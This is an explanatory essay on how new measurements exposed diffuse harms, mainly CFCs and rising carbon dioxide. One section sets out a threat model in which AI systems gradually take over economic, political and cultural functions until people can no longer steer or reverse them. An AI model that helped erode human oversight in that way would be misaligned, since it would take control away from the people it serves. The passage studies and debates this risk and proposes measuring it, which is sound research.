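# How new measurements revealed unseen, widespread harms, and what it would take to measure a gradual loss of human control over AI

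## Why a widespread harm can go unseen

A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people, places or years that no single case reveals it. For example, if a pollutant slightly raises everyone's risk of heart disease, the people it kills die years apart, and their death certificates list only a common illness, so they are harder to identify than the victims of a factory explosion. Several of the gravest environmental and medical harms of the twentieth century were diffuse. People lived with them for decades and recognised them only after somebody built a more sensitive instrument, reconstructed conditions from before the harm began, or counted cases in a new way.

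Since 2025, some researchers have argued that people could lose control over artificial intelligence (AI) in a similarly diffuse way, by handing work and judgement to AI systems a little at a time. Whether this is happening is disputed. If it is, it is hard to notice for reasons similar to those that hid the older harms.

### Five reasons for invisibility

Some agents act in amounts too small to measure. Every instrument has a detection limit, the smallest amount or change it can distinguish from zero, so a laboratory result of "none detected" means only that the amount is below that limit. A more sensitive instrument solves this problem, as one did for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant and spray-can gases that had spread through the world's air in amounts too small for ordinary equipment to detect. Studies of people have detection limits too. According to *The impact of new research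 technologies on our understanding of environmental causes*, many researchers in the 1970s and 1980s thought they could never detect the effects of low-level exposures such as other people's tobacco smoke, because errors in the data would hide them. More than 60 studies have since linked passive smoking to lung cancer, most of them finding a relative risk of about 1.25, which means five cases among exposed people for every four among the same number of unexposed people.

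A measurement also means little without a baseline, the level of a quantity before the suspected cause began to act. Once everyone has been exposed, no clean place or unexposed group remains to supply one. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that when exposure is uniform, the standard comparison of sick and healthy people identifies only those who are most susceptible. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gave the example of a population in which everyone had smoked the same amount. Researchers there would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and would have to find a second population that smoked little. Drinking water in Scotland, which is soft everywhere, is a similar case. Local softness shows no visible relation to deaths from heart disease within Scotland, but a clear association appears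 across the United Kingdom, where water ranges from soft to hard.

Samples laid down before the exposure began can provide the missing comparison. Old polar ice provided it for lead, which industry and petrol had spread across the globe. The lead in a layer of ice is a proxy for the lead in the air when the snow fell. A proxy is a quantity researchers measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to observe, and it is only as reliable as the link between the two.

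A slow change is hard to see when natural variation is larger. Suppose a quantity rises by half a per cent a year, while weather or season moves it three per cent in either direction. Neither memory nor a comparison of two successive years would reveal the rise, but after twenty years it would have reached ten per cent. A long, unbroken series of measurements separates the trend from the swings, as one did for carbon dioxide, whose annual increase was smaller than its seasonal rise and fall. Such a series depends on calibration, which is checking instruments against a known standard so that readings from different years and places can be compared. Without calibration, an ageing sensor can produce a false trend. Calibration mattered greatly when scientists had to decide whether low ozone readings over Antarctica came from the atmosphere or the equipment.

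Even a harm that kills may leave no recognisable victims, because each death has other possible explanations. This is a problem of attribution, which means establishing which source or cause produced an observed change. Radiation is an unusually well-studied example. In 2012 Wolfgang Weiss, who chaired the United Nations committee that assesses radiation risks, told delegates that nobody can firmly attribute a particular person's cancer to radiation, since other causes are often possible and radiation leaves no biological marker. A raised cancer rate in a whole population can be attributed to radiation, but only if the increase exceeds the statistical uncertainty, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee's Intention to Conclude Assessment*.

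Comparing disease rates in exposed and unexposed groups can therefore establish a cause that no individual case could. The standard example is smoking. In a study of British civil servants that Marmot cites, age, smoking and grade of employment together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in whether they died of lung cancer, because most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

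Comparisons of groups can also mislead because of confounders, which are factors linked to both the suspected cause and the outcome that can create a false association between them. British towns with soft water, for example, may also be colder or poorer than towns with hard water, and cold or poverty might account for the additional heart disease. A glossary from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explains that two populations differ in many ways besides the one under study, and any of those differences may be the real reason one is sicker.

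A harm can also go unseen because its source is so far away that the people who suffer it never think to look there. Chemical tracing and wind records can connect the two, and in the case of acid rain they linked damaged lakes to chimneys in other countries. A long delay hides the source in much the same way, because patients seldom start by mentioning an exposure that ended twenty years ago.

### One death in ten thousand

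Counting matters because a harm can be too rare for any one doctor to notice. Suppose a risk adds one death a year for every 10,000 people. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would see one such death every five years on average. If about one person in a hundred dies each year from all causes, the same practice loses about 20 patients a year, and chance alone commonly moves that figure up or down by four or five. The doctor therefore cannot recognise the additional death. Clinical skill would not help, because a single practice doesn't provide enough information to reveal the risk.

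A register of 50 million people records 5,000 of these deaths a year, on top of about 500,000 others. Chance variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so here it is about 700, and the excess is seven times as large. A larger register makes the excess easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to the population, while chance variation grows only with the square root. The excess reaches twice the chance variation once the register covers about 4 million people for a year, with 400 additional deaths against a variation of 200. A doctor with 2,000 patients would need 2,000 years of practice to collect as much evidence.

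Real registers are noisier than this. Influenza, cold winters and an ageing population all change the annual total, and 5,000 extra deaths would raise it by only 1%. Analysts can do better by sorting deaths by cause. If all 5,000 came from a disease that otherwise kills one person in 10,000 a year, deaths from that disease would double from 5,000 to 10,000, and any competent statistician would notice. The doctor would see two such deaths in five years instead of one, and still have no reason for suspicion. Sorting deaths by date reveals short episodes such as the London smog of 1952, which appeared in the weekly returns as excess mortality (deaths above the number expected for that place and season).

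The register still cannot show which 5,000 of the 10,000 people died because of the added risk. In *Attributing health effects and inferring risks at low doses*, Muller describes the usual compromise for radiation, in which specialists calculate an "assigned share" from the type of cancer, the dose, and the patient's sex and age. In the example, with no further information, the assigned share would be 50% for each person who died.

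The reverse calculation also calls for caution, because multiplying a tiny assumed risk by a very large population produces a death toll that nobody has observed. According to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*, the UN committee advises against doing this for radiation doses at or below the natural background. The 5,000 deaths are strong evidence if they appear in the register, but if they are calculated from an assumed risk, the figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

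### Gradual loss of human control

Gradual loss of human control is a slow decline in people's ability to understand, steer and reverse what AI-run systems do, without any single takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the most developed argument that this could happen. It starts from the ways people keep large institutions working in their interest. Some controls are explicit, such as votes and consumer choices. Others are implicit and arise because institutions need human participation to function. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats these people badly enough runs short of money or cooperation, which puts it under pressure to change course even without an election.

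AI could weaken both kinds of control by replacing the human participants. In the economy, AI systems would take over labour and then a growing share of the decisions about what to produce, so production would depend less on what people earn and want. They would also make more of what people read and watch, which would influence what people want as voters and buyers. A state that drew its revenue from automated industry and ran its offices and security services with AI would need its citizens' consent less. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics and culture, and culture in turn alters economic and political behaviour. They class the result as an existential risk because they think it could be effectively irreversible. It could happen without any AI system rebelling, if people keep handing over tasks because that is cheaper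 or quicker than keeping them.

The process could also begin well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, argues that people will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outperform unaided people but their work departs from human values, economically and culturally important work departs from those values too, even though a person is still nominally involved in all of it.

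All five reasons for invisibility would apply to a gradual loss of human control over AI, and the lack of a comparison looks the most serious. Kulveit and colleagues observe that implicit controls are hard to see because they have never been absent. Rose's problem of uniform exposure arises here with a protection instead of a harm, since nobody has seen a modern society operate without these controls. If most countries and firms adopt AI within the same few years, there will be no unexposed group to compare them with. Older statistics may supply part of a baseline. For example, labour's share of national income in the United States has stayed near 60% for about a century, but this measure covers only the economic part of the argument, and many things besides AI could lower it.

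When a person hands a single task or decision to an AI system, the loss of control is too small for any existing method to detect. A manager who accepts one AI-drafted recommendation gives up almost nothing, but the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe would consist of a great many such shifts. It would also have to be distinguished from the effects of business cycles and changes of government, and economic growth could mask it, since people can become richer while their influence shrinks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that small decreases in human control over military systems might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. It proposes repeated measurement over time, the same remedy that worked for slow environmental change.

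It would also be hard to attribute the harm to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as one possible proxy, but legislatures were passing complex laws long before AI could draft them. The damage would appear in a different institution from its source, rather than in a different place. Automation in private firms, for example, might years later leave a government less responsive to its citizens. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that specialists tend to study the economy, the state and culture in isolation, each trusting one of the others to correct the problem, and so overlook a declining reliance on humans in all three.

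A society that cannot tell whether it is losing control has already lost some, by the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). In that paper, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They hold that control comes in degrees and requires sensing, which means gathering information about whether things are going as intended. Sensing can fail because the information is distorted, too coarse or too late.

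People still disagree about whether any such decline is under way, and Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, not from a measured fall in human influence. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to remain cheap, decentralised and largely owned by humans, and sees no reason why AI systems in rival countries should collude against people. His point about collusion does not fully answer the argument, which relies on institutions ceasing to need people. Competition could bring that about at least as well as collusion could. His question about when humans were in control is harder to answer, because anyone who claims that control has declined has to say how much of it there was before, and there is no agreed figure.

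Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out opposition, public reflection and open conflict, any of which might slow or reverse the process. He adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, so resistance could start before anyone has measured a harm. Resistance might never start, however, if people saw the decline as a convenience.

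The British monarchy gives some support to both sides. Tax officials still act in the King's name, though he has no say in what they collect, so formal authority can last long after real power has gone. But the kings did not lose that power unnoticed. Their opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove James II from the throne in 1688.

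## Detecting trace gases: Lovelock's detector and the CFCs

CFCs make a good first case because their baseline is simple. The common ones have no known natural source, so any amount in the air must have come from a factory. The British scientist James Lovelock made trace amounts measurable with the electron capture detector, which he invented in the late 1950s. He most closely followed CFC-11, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam.

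### How the detector works

The detector is a small chamber containing two electrodes and a weak radioactive source. An unreactive carrier gas, usually nitrogen or a mixture of argon and methane, carries the sample through the chamber. The source emits fast electrons, which collide with molecules of the carrier gas and knock slower electrons loose (UCLouvain, *Gas Chromatography with Electron Capture Detector*). A voltage draws the slow electrons to the positive electrode, where they produce a small, constant current.

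Molecules that contain halogens, such as chlorine or bromine, attract electrons strongly. In the chamber, such a molecule captures a free electron and becomes a negative ion. According to Chromatography Online's *Electron Capture Detector*, the ion moves much more slowly than a free electron and is more likely to collide with a positive ion and lose its charge before reaching the electrode. Fewer charges therefore arrive, and the current falls by an amount that indicates how much of the substance is present.

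The method is sensitive because it is selective. Nitrogen and argon capture almost no electrons, so the current stays steady until something like a CFC arrives, and even a slight dip stands out. It also helps that a cubic centimetre of air at ground level contains about 25 million trillion molecules, so a gas present at one part per trillion still supplies 25 million of them. IUPAC's *electron capture detector*, an entry in the international glossary of chemical terms, gives a detection limit as low as one part per trillion, though the limit varies greatly between substances. The detector cannot measure high concentrations, as its upper limit is generally below one part per million.

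A fall in current does not show which substance caused it, because oxygen, which makes up a fifth of the air, captures some electrons, and many industrial gases capture them strongly. Lovelock therefore placed the detector at the end of a gas chromatograph, a long tube packed or coated with a material that holds some substances back longer than others. The substances leave the tube at different times, so each produces its own dip in the current. Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) describes an air sample collected south of New Zealand in which this technique readily detected sixteen compounds containing chlorine or bromine. Without the tube, all sixteen would have produced a single dip that nobody could interpret. To measure how much of a compound is present, the analyst also runs a mixture of known strength through the same equipment, which shows how large a dip a given amount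 produces.

### Ireland and the voyage of the Shackleton

Lovelock began measuring CFCs outdoors to settle an argument about haze. In *Measuring the atmosphere*, an interview recorded in 2001, he recalled that an east wind in summer sometimes cut visibility at his Wiltshire village to a few hundred yards. Friends at the weather service blamed farming, but he suspected smog from cities. To prove it, he measured CFCs, which only cities could have supplied, and found three times as much in the hazy air as in the clear air before it.

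He made similar measurements in the far west of Ireland and found CFCs even in air arriving from the Atlantic. Either they had drifted across from America or they were accumulating throughout the world. A voyage from north to south could show which, because a plume from America would fade with distance, while a gas accumulating worldwide would also be present in the far south.

According to Lovelock, the reviewers of his grant application called it bogus. One wrote that CFCs would be exceedingly difficult to measure even at parts per million, and Lovelock claimed he could measure them at parts per trillion. Officials at the research council could not overrule the reviewers, but they let him travel on the research ship *Shackleton* and paid his fare home from Montevideo. He took home-made apparatus that had cost a few hundred pounds.

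The ship sailed from Britain to Antarctica in 1971–72. According to Rowland, every air sample tested on the voyage contained CFC-11, at a concentration of about 70 parts per trillion in the northern hemisphere. Lovelock's notebook of readings, now in the Science Museum Group's collection (*James Lovelock's notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage*), records CFCs in both hemispheres. He published the results in *Nature* in 1973 with his colleagues Maggs and Wade. The southern readings were evidence that CFC-11 persists in the air. About 95% of it entered the air in the northern hemisphere, and a molecule takes some 15 months on average to mix into the other hemisphere, so a gas that broke down within weeks would not have reached the south in any quantity.

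### How much of the gas was still in the air

A stronger test of how long CFCs last is a mass balance, which compares the amount in the air with the amount ever released. The difference is the amount removed. The air samples have to come from remote places, because fresh emissions make city air unrepresentative of the atmosphere as a whole.

The total weight of CFC-11 in the air can be calculated from its concentration. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so one part per trillion is 1.8 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams, according to the National Academies, so each part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 25,000 tonnes. If the global average was 60 parts per trillion, slightly below the northern figure, the air held 1.5 million tonnes.

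Factories made about 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 1972, and output had been rising fast. If it had grown by 15% a year, a rate assumed for this example, all the CFC-11 made up to then would come to a little under seven times the latest year's output, or 2 million tonnes, and three quarters of it would still have been in the air. Some of the rest had not yet escaped from refrigerators and foam. People who worked from fuller records reached a similar result. Rowland called the quantity in the air "roughly comparable" to the total ever manufactured. Perfumer & Flavorist's *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, a trade-press account of industry-funded research, described it as comparable to, but less than, total releases.

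A short formula shows why this implied almost no removal in the lower atmosphere. If releases grow at a steady rate *g* and a molecule lasts *L* years on average, the amount in the air also grows at the rate *g*. Each year's releases then equal that growth plus the year's losses, which are 1/*L* of the amount in the air. The share of all past releases still in the air is *g* ÷ (*g* + 1/*L*). With growth of 15%, a lifetime of one year would leave 13% of the gas in the air, ten years would leave 60%, fifty years 88% and a hundred years 94%.

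Processes in the lower atmosphere remove many gases within a year or so, but the measured amount of CFC-11 was far too large for any of them to be removing it that quickly. However, the early balance could not determine the gas's lifetime. In the example, the results for lifetimes of fifty and a hundred years differ by only six percentage points, and errors in the concentrations or the production records could easily have been larger.

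Repeated measurements gave a better estimate of how long CFCs last in the atmosphere. Rowland reports that the northern concentration rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987, as expected for a gas that lasts many decades. By 1995, the best estimate of CFC-11's lifetime, made by comparing the total amount in the atmosphere with total releases, was 50 years. This method accounts for every removal process, including unknown ones.

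### From a harmless tracer to a predicted harm

Lovelock's 1973 paper stated that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes this line and says he later found it to be completely wrong. His opinion was reasonable for the air people breathe, where CFCs are almost inert and a few dozen parts per trillion is too little to poison anyone, but it did not address what eventually happened to the gas.

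Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, took up that question in 1973 with Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group. They first ruled out the usual ways a gas leaves the lower atmosphere. Some gases break apart when they absorb visible light, but CFC-11 is transparent to it. Others dissolve in rain, but CFC-11 hardly dissolves in water. Most carbon compounds oxidise because they contain carbon-hydrogen bonds, and CFC-11 has none.

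Ultraviolet light of very short wavelength can break the molecule. Oxygen and ozone high in the atmosphere absorb that light before it reaches the ground, so a CFC molecule is safe until it drifts to a height of roughly 25 or 30 kilometres. Very few molecules are that high at any moment, which explains the long lifetime. When the light does break one apart, it releases a chlorine atom in the part of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone, and two reactions follow:

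Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second consumes an oxygen atom that could have formed another one, and frees the chlorine to start again. Rowland says each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, and the world was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year at the time. Stolarski and Cicerone had already described the chlorine reactions in 1973 while studying volcanoes and rocket exhaust. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a far larger source of chlorine, and published the argument in June 1974. Since ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer, a thinner ozone layer would harm people far from any CFC factory.

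This argument depended on the same inertness that had reassured Lovelock. A more reactive gas would have broken down near the ground and never reached the ozone layer.

Molina and Rowland had inferred a harm from chemistry, but nobody had observed it. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone, and found that CFC-11 became scarcer with height much as the calculations had predicted. This confirmed that the gas reached the stratosphere and broke down there, but not that ozone was declining.

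In *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), the US Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere explained why a decline in ozone would be hard to detect. Its best estimate was that CFCs had so far reduced ozone by 0.5% to 1%, and possibly by as much as 2%. Ozone varies by more than that from day to day and from year to year, and over the northern hemisphere it appeared to have risen by 5% to 10% between 1955 and 1970. The task force thought that only an average fall of 5% to 10%, lasting several years, could be reliably attributed to human activity. It also named findings that would undermine the prediction that CFCs deplete ozone, such as an unknown natural process that removed chlorine from the stratosphere, or far more natural chlorine there than CFCs contributed.

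In 1975, CFCs were easy to detect, but the predicted ozone loss was perhaps a tenth of the smallest loss the ozone record could reveal. Better measurements of CFCs could not solve that problem. Detecting the harm took a separate record of ozone, from which British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica in 1985. Similarly, figures on how much work people delegate to AI systems measure exposure, but showing that people are losing control would require measuring the effects of that exposure.

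### Emissions that nobody had reported

Under an international treaty, countries phased out CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Continued measurements of the air became a check on those reports. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration fills pairs of flasks with air about once a week at 12 remote sites, when the wind blows from a clean direction. It analyses the samples with electron capture detectors and, separately, with mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight. Staff keep the two sets of instruments calibrated independently by re-measuring stored cylinders of air, and the readings stayed consistent to within 0.1 or 0.2 parts per trillion between 2010 and 2017.

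That consistency made a small anomaly visible. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration had fallen by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. The decline should then have sped up as less gas leaked from old foam, but it slowed to about 1.0 part per trillion a year by 2015–17. They calculated emissions with a mass balance, this time treating the rate of removal as known. Emissions had averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–12 and 67,000 in 2014–16, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

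A slower decline could also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, or that winds were moving it differently. Montzka and colleagues therefore compared its concentration in the northern and southern hemispheres. The difference had grown by half, which fits a new northern source. When they simulated the atmosphere with recorded winds and constant emissions, no such growth appeared. But the winds accounted for some of the slowdown, and the true increase in emissions may have been as little as half the calculated figure.

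Readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii indicated that CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall each autumn along with those of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities, and the winds on the high days had come from that direction. Leaks from old products were an unlikely explanation, because the leakage rate would have had to double in about fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

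It is hard to locate a source from remote stations because the gas is well mixed by the time it reaches them. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations closer to the suspected region, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where pollution arrives in distinct plumes. They used weather data to simulate how plumes would travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions would reproduce the measured peaks. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, an account by members of the team, puts the increase from eastern China at around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–17, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces. That is about half of the central estimate for the global rise.

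The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. But the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories. The stations in South Korea and Japan later recorded the resulting fall in emissions. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimated the region's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000, back to their level before the rise.

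## Continuous monitoring: the Keeling curve

The Keeling curve is a graph of carbon dioxide levels in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, since March 1958. It is named after Charles David Keeling, the American geochemist who began the measurements and directed them until his death in 2005.

The human contribution was harder to identify for carbon dioxide than for CFCs. Any CFC-11 in the air had to come from a factory, whereas plants, soils and oceans had always exchanged carbon dioxide with the air, in far larger amounts than people released by burning fuel. Carbon dioxide was easy to detect, but its presence didn't show that people were changing the atmosphere. Researchers had to show that its concentration was rising from year to year, and then that fossil fuels were responsible.

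### Why scattered readings settled nothing

Scientists had speculated since the nineteenth century that burning coal might add carbon dioxide to the air and warm it, but their measurements disagreed too much to show any trend. Keeling, in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, recalled that published values ranged from below 200 parts per million (ppm) in the far north to above 350 ppm in continental and equatorial air. After a conference in 1954, Scandinavian institutions set up 15 stations to take regular readings, which also varied widely from place to place and from day to day. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could change the level.

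Averaging many readings would have taken years to reveal the rise. Suppose single readings scatter by 20 ppm around the true value. The mean of 100 readings is then uncertain by 2 ppm, and the difference between two such yearly means by almost 3 ppm. If carbon dioxide rises by 0.75 ppm a year, the total rise takes seven or eight years to reach twice that uncertainty. This estimate is optimistic because averaging reduces only random errors. If the stations in one year were closer to cities than those in another, more readings would not remove the bias.

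By 1958 the Scandinavian data also seemed to support the view that all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuel was staying in the air, when only about half of it was.

Keeling had reason to think much of the scatter was avoidable. In 1955, while at the California Institute of Technology, he began collecting air in glass flasks from forests, mountains and beaches. He froze the carbon dioxide out of each sample with liquid nitrogen and measured its pressure with a mercury manometer. On sunny days he kept finding nearly the same value, about 315 ppm, even a short distance from dense vegetation. The air apparently had a stable background level of carbon dioxide, which one well-placed station might track.

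Most of the people planning the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58, saw no need for expensive instruments to measure carbon dioxide. Its concentration appeared to vary so much that they thought ordinary chemical analysis would always be accurate enough. But most of this variation came from imprecise analysis and poorly chosen sites. Keeling admitted he had only a few hints that contradicted the published data, the best of them five days of nearly constant readings in the White Mountains of California.

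### Keeping the readings comparable

The manometer was accurate, but each sample took over an hour. For continuous measurement, Keeling chose an infrared gas analyser designed for factories. Carbon dioxide absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so the more of it there is in a stream of air, the less of that light passes through. The analyser recorded the result as a continuous pen line on a paper chart. Its makers did not claim that it was accurate enough for this purpose. Harry Wexler, director of research at the US Weather Bureau, decided to back the plan after a fifteen-minute interview, before Keeling had been able to test an analyser.

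An analyser's response drifts with age and air pressure, so Keeling's group calibrated it constantly against gases of known concentration. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) describes the procedure. Every 20 minutes the equipment switched from outside air to a cylinder of reference gas for ten minutes. Staff compared each of these working cylinders 20 or 30 times with longer-lasting ones at the observatory, and 30 times with a similar set at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. They compared the observatory's longer-lasting cylinders with the Scripps set at least fifty times before use and fifty times after. They also compared some of the Scripps cylinders at least 150 times with gases whose concentration they had established by manometer. A manometer measures a gas's pressure, which gives the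 number of molecules when the volume and temperature are known, so the calibration rested on these basic physical quantities rather than on any one analyser.

This procedure uncovered two errors. The first arose because the reference gases were carbon dioxide in pure nitrogen, and the analyser responded differently to carbon dioxide in air, which contains oxygen. At 320 ppm, the Mauna Loa readings were about 4 ppm too low, equivalent to about five years' growth. Because this error was nearly constant, correcting it raised the whole curve but barely changed its slope. The second error was a drift in the reference scale of only 0.06 ppm a year, but it made the slope too shallow, hiding about 0.7 ppm of the 10.7 ppm rise between 1959 and 1971.

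The site avoided much of the variation that had troubled the Scandinavians. The observatory stands on bare lava 3,400 metres above sea level, in the middle of the Pacific, so most of the air that reaches it has mixed over great distances. Local conditions still affect some readings. Volcanic vents about 4 kilometres upslope release carbon dioxide at night. In the daytime, air rises from the forests below, where photosynthesis has removed some of the gas, and on summer afternoons the reading can fall by up to 5 ppm. Cars also became a problem after workers finished a paved road in 1969. Large midday peaks became less frequent after a locked chain closed the road in March 1971.

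Keeling's group used fixed rules for rejecting contaminated air. Gas from a nearby source has not had time to mix, so it arrives in irregular bursts and makes the pen line jump. The group discarded those stretches and based the daily averages only on periods when the concentration stayed steady for several hours, typically at night, when the wind blows down the mountain. Anyone filling a flask by hand at the South Pole had to stop exhaling and walk ten steps into the wind to keep their breath out of the sample.

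Discarding readings made the record cleaner but did not create the rise in CO2. To check whether selection had biased the result, Keeling and colleagues averaged all their readings except the 4% or so with visibly erratic traces. From 1965 to 1971, these annual averages never differed from the strictly selected ones by more than 0.22 ppm, because low afternoon readings tended to cancel high midday ones.

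### A small rise beneath a large swing

Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose by an average of 0.75 ppm a year in 1959–63, based on figures in *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The rise varied from year to year: it was 0.94 ppm in 1959, 0.50 in 1960 and 0.96 in 1961. The seasonal swing was about 6 ppm, about eight times the average annual rise. Carbon dioxide peaks in May, falls through the northern summer as plants take it up, and climbs again from autumn as they decay.

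Keeling recognised the seasonal cycle in carbon dioxide only when it began to repeat. The analyser's readings rose for two months after it started in March 1958, a power failure stopped it for several weeks, and by July the concentration had dropped below the March value. The swing at first looked like a malfunction, and Keeling feared that the results would be "hopelessly erratic".

Someone who measured the air one May and again in October of the following year would have found about 5 ppm less carbon dioxide, although the underlying level had risen by 1 ppm. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes the seasonal cycle and leaves the year's rise plus noise. The monthly averages at Mauna Loa scatter by about 0.27 ppm around a smooth curve of season and trend, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by 0.27 × √2, or 0.38 ppm. A yearly rise of 0.75 ppm is only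 about twice that. But averaging the twelve comparisons from a full year reduces the uncertainty to about 0.11 ppm if the months are independent, and the rise is nearly seven times that. Neighbouring months are not fully independent, so the true margin is smaller, but two years of data are enough to show an increase.

The planners had hoped to establish a baseline to check against 10 or 20 years later. But *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) already reported a rise of 0.5 to 1.2 ppm a year over the northern Pacific and about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole.

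But two years were too few to measure the long-term rate. The South Pole figure was close to the 1.4 ppm a year expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had stayed in the air, which suggested that the oceans were absorbing none of it. Keeling warned that a small natural fluctuation could have produced this match by chance. By early 1962, with four years of data, he could tell that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was accumulating in the air.

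Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, originally favoured large surveys of air and ocean, perhaps once a decade. According to Scripps's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, with only a handful of widely spaced measurements, a critic could reasonably have asked whether the later ones were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. In the continuous record, each year's seasonal cycle provides a check on the instruments, and a jump caused by faulty equipment would stand out.

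According to NOAA, the annual mean rose 19.4%, from 315.98 ppm in 1959 to 377.38 ppm in 2004. NOAA's preliminary monthly value for June 2026 is 431.44 ppm, up from 429.61 ppm a year earlier. June is close to the seasonal peak, so both figures are somewhat higher than an annual mean would be. Growth has also accelerated, from an average of 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s to 2.64 ppm a year from 2015 to 2024.

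### Tracing the increase to fossil fuel

Showing what caused the rise requires evidence beyond the curve itself, and the simplest is a mass balance like the one for CFC-11. Around 1960 fossil fuels released enough carbon dioxide to raise the concentration by about 1.4 ppm a year, but it rose by only about 0.75. Oceans and plants must have absorbed the remaining 0.65 ppm. Nature as a whole was therefore taking up more carbon dioxide than it gave out, so it cannot have been the source of the increase. The rise has continued to track fossil-fuel emissions, and Scripps reports that the whole curve, including the way it steepens, fits the simple assumption that 57% of those emissions stay in the air.

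Carbon isotopes provide a separate test. Most carbon atoms are carbon-12, and about one in a hundred is the slightly heavier carbon-13. Plants take up carbon-12 a little more readily, so plant matter contains proportionally less carbon-13 than the air does. The same is true of the coal, oil and gas that formed from ancient organisms, so burning them lowers the proportion of carbon-13 in the air. Keeling compared air from 1955–56 with air from 1977–78 and found that the proportion had fallen.

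Carbon-13 measurements cannot distinguish carbon dioxide from burning coal from carbon dioxide from burning forests, since both fuels came from living things. Keeling's 1960 paper used carbon-13 to show that land plants caused the seasonal swing in carbon dioxide, but this did not identify the source of the long-term rise. Radioactive carbon-14 can distinguish coal from wood. Half of it decays in about 5,700 years, so a living tree contains some and coal millions of years old contains none. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuel therefore dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and tree rings had revealed this dilution by the early 1950s. Nuclear weapons tests then added large amounts of carbon-14 to the atmosphere, so wood that grew before the tests gives the clearest evidence of the dilution.

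Measuring oxygen helps to exclude other sources of the added carbon dioxide. Burning coal uses one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide it produces, and burning natural gas uses two. Carbon dioxide from a volcano or a warming ocean would enter the air without consuming any oxygen. The expected loss of oxygen is only a few parts per million a year out of about 209,000, which was too small to measure reliably until Keeling's son Ralph, also a geochemist, developed an instrument for it in the 1980s. The San Diego Reader's *Keepers of the curve* notes that oxygen has fallen as carbon dioxide has risen. Decaying plants also use up oxygen, so identifying fossil fuels as the source requires the carbon-14 evidence as well.

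### The missing months of 1964

The record nearly ended several times. The money from the International Geophysical Year was running out by November 1958, and the measurements continued because a colleague at Scripps, Hans Suess, gave up about ten thousand dollars meant for his own research. In 1963 Congress cut the budgets of the science agencies. Keeling had to abandon the continuous analyser in Antarctica, and staff at Mauna Loa heard that their observatory would probably close. The Mauna Loa analyser broke down in the spring of 1964, when there was no full-time technician. Keeling got enough money from the National Science Foundation to resume, but the record has no measurements for February to April of that year.

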